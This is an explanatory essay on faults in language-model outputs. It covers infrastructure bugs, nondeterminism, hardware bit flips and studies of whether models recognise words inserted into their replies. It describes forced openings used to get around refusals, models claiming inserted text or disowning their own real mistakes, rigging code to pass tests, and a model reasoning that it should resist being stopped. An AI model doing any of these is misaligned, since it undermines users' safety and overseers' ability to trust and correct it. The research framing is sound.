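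An odd token often does no harm, because the model can correct itself in the following sentences. It matters more when something acts on the token immediately, such as a program that transfers money as soon as it receives an amount.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's replies worse. All three were in the systems that run the models, not in the models themselves.

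The first bug, introduced on August 5, misrouted some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used the programming tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic describes the effect on the text only as a drop in quality.

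These errors were correlated. Anthropic explains that once a request had gone to a wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go to the same one. If 0.8% of messages had been misrouted independently, about a third of 50-message conversations would have included at least one bad reply. If every message in a conversation had gone to the same server as the first, only 0.8% of conversations would have been affected, but every reply in them would have been bad.

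The second bug changed the token probabilities before the program drew from them, and the draw itself worked correctly. On August 25 Anthropic misconfigured some of its TPUs, the Google chips that run part of its service. This occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some people writing in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The bug affected two Opus models until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

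The third bug could remove the best token from consideration. Claude is too large for one chip, so finding the most likely tokens means sorting probabilities from many chips. Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this, expecting it to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens.

In December 2024 its engineers had noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared at a temperature of zero. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits, so different steps could produce different most likely tokens. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a worse fault in the approximate method. That method returned completely wrong results in some configurations.

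If this fault removed "left" from the button panel's options, the model would output "right" 95% of the time at a temperature of 1 and every time at zero. Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling but does not protect against a fault in the list of candidates.

This bug affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5, according to *Model output quality* (2025), the incident report Anthropic kept while investigating. Anthropic thinks the bug probably also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company published the share of requests affected only for the routing bug.

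### Why the bugs were hard to find

Anthropic's own tests didn't detect the problems that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Small error rates are also hard to see in a test score. Suppose a working model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly. If the routing bug ruined 0.8% of its replies, its score would fall by 0.64 percentage points, but chance alone typically moves such a score by about 1.3 points.

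The three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different kinds of chip, so the complaints didn't suggest a single cause. The third bug was especially erratic. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and the result could depend on whether the engineers had their debugging tools on. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, the engineers didn't immediately connect the increase with the routine change they had made that day.

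Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and promising to run them continuously on the servers customers use, where a routing error would show up. Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, thought this missed an easier remedy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes him as being struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time. His point seems fair for the third bug, since a unit test could check directly whether the most likely token is still on the list. Unit tests would have helped less with the routing bug, because each server may have worked as configured.

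Users can't always tell a fault from a deliberate change. Anthropic later found that having Claude Code think for a medium length of time made it slightly less intelligent on most tasks but much faster, so it rolled out a change. Users may have experienced this as another drop in quality, but the company had changed the policy while the error channel stayed the same.

### Different answers to the same request

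A model can give different answers to identical requests at a temperature of zero even when nothing is broken. Computers store only a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the steps can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

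*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traced most of this variation to how servers group requests. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Changing the batch size can change the order of the additions. The company reported getting 80 different replies when it sent the same request to an open model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. All the replies were identical for about the first 100 tokens. When the company rewrote the calculations so that they no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same.

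The error channel therefore has a hidden state, the amount of traffic from other people. For most users, this traffic is unrelated to their payoffs. But a model that gives financial advice might be busiest when markets are falling, and its rounding errors would then vary with the market it was advising on.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much the hardware and the number format matter. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, using two types of GPU (the graphics chips that run most language models), two or four chips, and three batch sizes. The table shows how much the results of one small reasoning model varied across these set-ups on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems:

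| Number format | Bits for the digits | Standard deviation of accuracy | Standard deviation of reply length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 | 10 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 | 23 | 0 | 0 |

With only 30 problems, each one is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers are enough to produce these figures. On a set of 500 problems, more than 90% of the replies in BF16 differed somewhere, but the standard deviation was only about one point. Most of the differences in wording didn't change how many answers were right. In FP32, only 2.2% of the replies differed.

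The replies diverge where two tokens are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up. In another set-up, after the same text, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. This small shift changes the token every time under greedy decoding, but would change it only about 3% of the time under random sampling.

Neither token is clearly a slip, because the model gives them nearly equal probability and neither set-up is more correct than the other. But a predictor that runs a copy of the model on another machine could still get a different reply from the one it was trying to predict.

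Making a model's replies identical takes extra time or memory. FP32 takes about twice as much time and memory as BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in 16 bits and doing the arithmetic in 32. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies differ. *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines' method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A fix in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) adds less than 4% to the running time for small batches. It brings replies in different number formats closer together but doesn't guarantee that they match.

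### Bit flips and faulty chips

Chips can also make arithmetic errors. Engineers call it silent data corruption when a hardware fault produces a wrong result and nothing reports an error. The cause may be a manufacturing defect, wear, unstable voltage, or a particle that flips a bit from 0 to 1 or back.

Most real bit flips have no effect, unlike the ray in Eve's problem, which always reversed her decision. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits while six small language models were running on a GPU. A single flip changed nothing in 78.3% of runs. In the rest, the program crashed or at least one token changed without any warning.

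With eight flips, 85.6% of runs went wrong. If each flip had a 21.7% chance of causing a failure, independent of the others, 85.9% would have, so the flips seem to have acted almost independently. Most of the added failures were crashes, which the operator can at least notice.

The effect of a flipped bit depends heavily on its position. A 32-bit number has one bit for its sign, eight for its order of magnitude and 23 for its digits. In one run, a flip in the top magnitude bit turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷, which spread through the later calculations and changed the output. Flips in this position silently changed the output in up to 24% of runs, compared with less than 1% for the lowest digits.

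These figures apply only once a flip has occurred. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) estimated how often flips would occur on Google's planned TPU satellites. They placed a TPU in a proton beam and found one silent corruption for every 14 to 20 rad of radiation, depending on the task. A shielded satellite would receive about 150 rad a year, or roughly one corruption in 3 million inferences if the model ran one inference (one use of the model) per second. Radiation on the ground would cause corruptions at a much lower rate.

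An odd token is therefore poor evidence of a particle strike. Suppose a model in orbit samples an odd token by chance about one token in 10,000. Even if every inference produced a single token and every corruption produced an odd one, ordinary sampling would produce about 300 odd tokens for each one caused by radiation.

Some faults cause repeated errors rather than a single one. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) tested a small image-recognition system in a proton beam. After one fault, it gave wrong answers for 39 images in a row, each time naming a category that none of the test images belonged to. It kept running at its normal speed, and the system log, a memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. Memon and colleagues recommend checking the system's answers, which would have caught this fault.

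The effects of a fault in a language model can persist in two ways. A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every token until the operator reloads the model. A flipped bit that affects only one step can still change a token, and all the text the model writes afterward depends on that token. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) says that errors can grow in this way until the text becomes incoherent or drifts off topic.

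Faulty chips on the ground also tend to make errors in patterns. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn for producing silent errors. They trained the same model on each of these and on a healthy machine, and compared the results. On the worst machine, almost 3% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong on average, while some of the others made no errors in that test. Errors came in bursts separated by long periods of correct results. A simulation study, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), likewise concludes that GPU errors are structured and not independent.

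Ma and colleagues also cite figures from Google and Meta. Google estimated one silent corruption every week or two while training Gemini. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one for every 400 years of a single GPU's work. The true rate may be higher, since Meta could count only the errors it eventually noticed. *RangeGuard* (2026) reports that memory errors the hardware did detect caused 72 interruptions in the same 54 days.

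During training, a wrong result can carry over into the model's weights. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the errors never distorted a training step by more than about 5%, but over many steps the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine. Most of the models still performed about as well as those trained without errors. But on a few machines, the errors caused sudden jumps in the training loss, a measure of how badly the model is doing, and some of these jumps ruined the weights completely. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that the largest errors aren't always the most harmful, because some of them fade while smaller ones bias later steps.

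*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes watching for suspicious updates and repeating the latest training step when one appears. This worked in tests on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. It suits temporary faults best, since a permanently defective chip could repeat the error.

### Generating with one program and training with another

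Rounding differences also cause a problem in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often use a fast program to generate the answers and a different one to adjust the weights. Both programs use the same weights, but they do the arithmetic differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same answer.

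Many training methods, like Sarsa, are on-policy, meaning they assume that the answers come from the policy they are improving. Here the answers come from a slightly different policy. Unlike a robot that can't reliably detect which way it turned, the training program has an exact record of the tokens the model wrote, but it assigns them the wrong probabilities.

The standard correction is to multiply each sample's effect by an importance weight. Let π(a) be the probability that the training program gives to token a, and μ(a) the probability with which the generating program drew it:

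importance weight of a = π(a) / μ(a)

If f(a) is the effect of token a on the model, the average corrected effect is:

Σₐ μ(a) × [π(a) / μ(a)] × f(a) = Σₐ π(a) × f(a)

The right-hand side is the average that the training program would get from its own samples. Suppose the generating program outputs "right" 5% of the time, but the training program assigns it a probability of 4%. Each "right" then counts as 0.8 of a sample, and each "left" as 0.96 / 0.95, or about 1.01.

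The weight of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' weights. If the training program's probability were 0.1% higher for every token, a reply of 10,000 tokens would have a weight of about 22,000 and would far outweigh all the others. If the differences were instead randomly up or down, they would mostly cancel, and the weight would usually be within about 10% of 1. Developers can cap the weights, but this leaves some of the error uncorrected.

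Thinking Machines tested the correction in 2025. Training was stable with importance weights but became unstable without them, except when the company made the two programs' calculations match exactly, which left nothing to correct.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* cites two other proposals. One is to use FP16, which has three more bits of precision than BF16, making rounding errors about eight times smaller. The other is to remove the least likely tokens from the vocabulary during training. Rounding errors can be large relative to these tokens' very small probabilities, which can give the tokens extreme weights.

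Importance weights can't correct for tokens that the generating program never draws. If a cut-off like Anthropic's removes a token that has a nonzero probability under the training program, its probability under the generating program, μ, is zero, and no sample shows what the token would have led to. Like the agent that never takes the $10, the training program can't learn the token's value unless the operator lets the model draw it sometimes.

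## Language models judging whether an output was their own

If an unlikely random draw or a computing fault puts an odd word in a language model's reply, the model has to continue from that word. People can also put words in a model's replies. Some companies let customers write the beginning of a reply, and a program that stores a conversation can change the model's earlier replies before sending them back to the model.

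The text of a reply doesn't show who chose each word. If D is the distribution the model computed just before a word, and A is the word that ended up in the reply, the text contains only A. But the model also stores some of its internal calculations from earlier in the conversation and uses them to write each new word, so it may still have traces of D.

### Asking a model whether it meant a word

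Lindsey tested whether Anthropic's Claude models use such traces in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published by Anthropic in 2025). In each trial, the model had to read an ordinary sentence and say what word it thought of. Lindsey filled in a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's answer, then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually said it was an accident.

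The models could have worked out from the text alone that the inserted word wasn't theirs, since "bread" is a strange response to a sentence about a telescope. Lindsey therefore altered the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to talk about bread and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Lindsey then repeated the trial, adding this pattern to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the inserted word. With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident significantly less often.

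The experiment covered nine Claude models and 50 pairs of sentences and words. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one. Lindsey also ran three checks:

- Adding the pattern for an unrelated word showed how much of the effect came from disturbing the model at all. Lindsey counted only the drop beyond this.
- Adding the "bread" pattern after the inserted word, while Opus 4.1 read the question, had no similar effect.
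- Asking the models to copy out the sentence tested whether the added pattern had simply overwritten it.

These results suggest that the model compares the word with its earlier activations. If so, a fault that changed those activations could make a wrong word look intended. The model may also be rereading a sentence that now seems related to bread, and the copying test doesn't rule this out.

When a model accepted the inserted word, it made up a reason for having thought of it. In one trial, it retracted its explanation as bizarre. Lindsey calls these abilities "highly unreliable". In a related experiment, Lindsey added a pattern and asked the model whether it noticed an "injected thought". Opus 4.1 noticed and named the thought only about 20% of the time, though it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an added pattern.

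### Replications and criticisms

G. and Lindsey (2026) found a similar effect in an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They asked it to think of a food and describe it, but started its answer with "Haggis is". The model usually reported afterwards that someone had supplied the opening. They then replaced its stored calculations for the question with those for a request to describe haggis. In the five topics where the model had reliably detected the opening, the probability that it reported a supplied opening had been between 56% and 99%. After the replacement, it fell to 16% in one topic and below 1% in the other four.

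When the model had chosen its own topic, a similar swap could do the reverse and make it disown its answer in all eight subjects. The swap worked even just before the verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report the result. But the swap also changes the model's memory of the question, so the model may be checking whether the answer fits the question rather than a plan.

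Most of the criticism concerns the injected thoughts. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a topic but its activations were left unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B, which had seemed good at detecting injected thoughts, also reported them in this condition. When given a choice between an altered prompt, altered activations and no change, it did little better than chance. Singh and colleagues conclude that such models may detect that something is odd without identifying its source. They couldn't test the Claude models because only Anthropic can alter those models' activations.

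Other attempts to reproduce the injected-thought result in open models have had mixed results:

- *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion weights detected earlier injections 39.9% of the time, with 0.8% false alarms, but only after reading an explanation of how it might do so.
- *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failure with a much larger model, but tested only two concepts.
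- *Introspection or entropy* tested 14 models and traced the changes in their answers to how confident they already were in "yes" or "no".
- Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates without false alarms, and concluded that the ability comes largely from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

A general sense that something is odd can't easily explain the result with inserted words, because adding the "bread" pattern was itself a disturbance, yet it made the models less likely to say that something had gone wrong.

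### Defending inserted words and disowning real errors

A model that wrongly accepts an inserted word as its own may defend it and build further errors on it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) forced ten open models to begin answering harmful requests, then asked them Lindsey's question. When the forced opening had changed whether a model refused, the models still said they had intended an average of 25.3% of the resulting replies.

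These models seem to judge whether a reply was their own largely by whether they would normally refuse to give it. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the part of the models' activations most closely linked to refusal, the models claimed forced and natural replies as their own at nearly the same rate. The unmodified Qwen models also did so when the forced opening was harmless. The wording of the question mattered too. The three largest Qwen models almost always answered no when asked whether anyone had tampered with their replies, whether or not someone had.

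In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues asked models harmless questions, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters. They kept only the questions that a model answered consistently, then inserted text arguing for the other answer. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written the text, it denied writing between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing its own text. With the most helpful instructions they tried, it identified 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

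Opus 4.5 often noticed an insertion without changing course, or changed course without noticing:

| Where the text was inserted | Disowned the text but followed it | Changed course but claimed the text |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 4% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |

Writing style mainly affected whether models disowned the text, while its disagreement with their usual preference mainly affected whether they changed course.

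The opposite risk is that a model denies making its real mistakes, which would hide problems its developers need to fix. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to say an attempt was theirs if it had succeeded than if it had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 denied that nearly all the attempts were its own, including most of its own successful ones. In another test, Opus 4.5 denied responsibility for 88% of inserted conversations in which it appeared to have done something seriously harmful. Wang and colleagues had no real examples of it doing such things, so they couldn't measure how often it would deny those too.

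### How likely is a fault?

Suppose a model finds a strange word in its reply. Faults affect one word in 10,000. This particular word has a probability of one in a million when the model is working normally and one in 100 when there is a fault. By Bayes' theorem:

P(fault | word) = (0.0001 × 0.01) / (0.0001 × 0.01 + 0.9999 × 0.000001) ≈ 50%

The word is 10,000 times likelier under a fault, which almost exactly cancels the odds of about 10,000 to 1 against one. The answer depends heavily on the normal rate, which is hard to estimate for such a rare word:

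| Probability of the word in normal operation | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |

A model that doesn't know its sampling temperature may badly misjudge how often it would normally produce an output. At the button panel, "stop" had a probability of 0.0006% at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.24% at a temperature of 1. If the other figures stay the same, the chance of a fault after seeing "stop" is 14% at the lower temperature and 0.04% at the higher one.

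An output is evidence of a fault to the extent that it would be likelier under a fault than without one. A low probability isn't enough by itself. If a model writes 100 tokens that each had a probability of 50%, the chance of that exact sequence was less than one in 10³⁰, even though nothing has gone wrong.

If two strange words were independent draws from the same system, whether faulty or healthy, a second word as unlikely as the first would raise the chance of a fault from 50% to 99.99%. But a model tends to continue whatever is already in the text, so one strange word can make another quite normal.

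The calculation also ignores the possibility that a person inserted the word. If someone has inserted one word in 1,000, and 10% of inserted words are this particular one, the chance that it was inserted is 98%, and the chance of a fault falls to about 1%.

The model's impression of whether it wrote a passage is also evidence, but it can be weak. If half of all passages are insertions, and the model disowns 35% of those and none of its own, a passage it accepts as its own still has a 39% chance of being an insertion. When insertions are rare, false alarms become the main problem. If only one passage in 10,000 is an insertion, and the model still disowns 35% of insertions but also one in 1,000 of its own passages, a passage it disowns has only a 3.4% chance of being an insertion.

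Even an agent that follows causal decision theory can use all this evidence, because the word is already in the record and isn't part of the choice the agent is still making.

### Carrying on, correcting, reporting or stopping

A model doesn't always need to know whether it chose a word in its output. If its reply gives the wrong amount for a payment, it should correct the amount whoever wrote it. If someone asked it for a random number and it drew an unlikely one, it should carry on, because the draw was part of its policy. The cause of an error matters mainly because a lasting fault will produce more errors.

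Suppose a model that processes invoices finds a wrong amount in its earlier work. It was either a one-off slip or the result of a lasting fault, and the model's options have these costs:

| | One-off slip | Lasting fault |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as if the amount were right | $500 | $10,000 |
| Correct it and continue | $0 | $9,500 |
| Correct it, report it and continue | $20 | $2,000 |
| Stop until someone has checked the system | $300 | $300 |

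The model should correct the amount without reporting it when the chance of a lasting fault is below about 0.27%, correct and report it when the chance is between that and about 14%, and stop when the chance is higher. Suppose the wrong amount is the strange word from the calculation above, and any fault is a lasting one. The model should then stop if the word's normal rate is one in a million, correct and report the error if the rate is one in 10,000, and only correct it if the rate is one in 1,000. The model can therefore choose the wrong response if it misestimates the normal rate.

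These losses apply only if nobody has relied on the wrong amount yet. If the user may have relied on it, the model has to mention the error, however it arose. The safest thing for the model to say is that the amount was wrong and that it can't explain why, because "I didn't write that" could be false, and so could an invented reason for having written it.

Models rarely point out, unless asked, that a reply was not their own. Wang and colleagues tested 14 models by replacing their replies in ordinary conversations. When asked about the replies, several models could tell original from replaced ones well above chance. Given one of each, Opus 4.6, the best of them, would rate the replaced reply as more suspicious about 80% of the time. But when the researchers just asked the models to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever pointed out a replacement, and they rarely did.

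### Training models to recover

To recover from an unwanted opening, a model has to change course, whether or not it knows who wrote the opening. Anthropic trains Claude models to do this because people use forced openings to get around refusals, and Lindsey describes them as reasonably good at it. Nguyen and colleagues cite an argument that current safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, and that extending it to later tokens would help models recover.

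Teaching a model to recognise a forced opening doesn't necessarily help it recover. Nguyen and colleagues trained nine open models to claim their natural replies and disown forced ones. All six models with at least 8 billion weights improved on Lindsey's question, mostly by claiming more of their natural replies, but the improvement didn't carry over to the question about tampering. The training also made most of the models more likely to go along with a harmful opening.

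Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happened because a model uses the same weights to continue a reply and to answer questions about it, so training the model on one task changes how it does the other. They recommend having a separate system check a model's output instead of relying on the model's own reports.

Wang and colleagues warned models in advance that some of their text might not be their own. The models then classified more insertions as not their own and changed course more often, but they also misclassified more of their own text.

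### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

A fault in a model's values or reasoning is harder to deal with than an odd word, because the model has to use the same values and reasoning to look for it. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that training is far from perfect and that any version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views without knowing it. They therefore ask Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, such as an instruction to stop, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning."

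Suppose 1% of versions of a model have flawed values. A sound version concludes in one task per million that it should resist being stopped, and a flawed version reaches the same conclusion in one task per 100. A version that reaches this conclusion has a 99% chance of being flawed. Its confidence doesn't lower that figure if a flawed version would be just as confident.

A model could make this calculation each time, but a fault might distort the calculation too. Askell and colleagues instead ask for a standing commitment, which doesn't require Claude to detect that anything is wrong. They generally prefer judgment to rules, but think rules make sense where errors are very serious or judgment may not be reliable enough.

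However, stopping has downsides under the constitution, in which Askell and colleagues write that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. They want Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, though not necessarily to fix them. If it can't find a real solution, they want it to tell the user rather than rig the code to pass its tests. The same approach would favour reporting an unexplained error over hiding it or abandoning the task.

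A standing commitment can also fail, since a fault in training could weaken it along with the model's other values. This is one reason Askell and colleagues want people to be able to find and correct such faults themselves.
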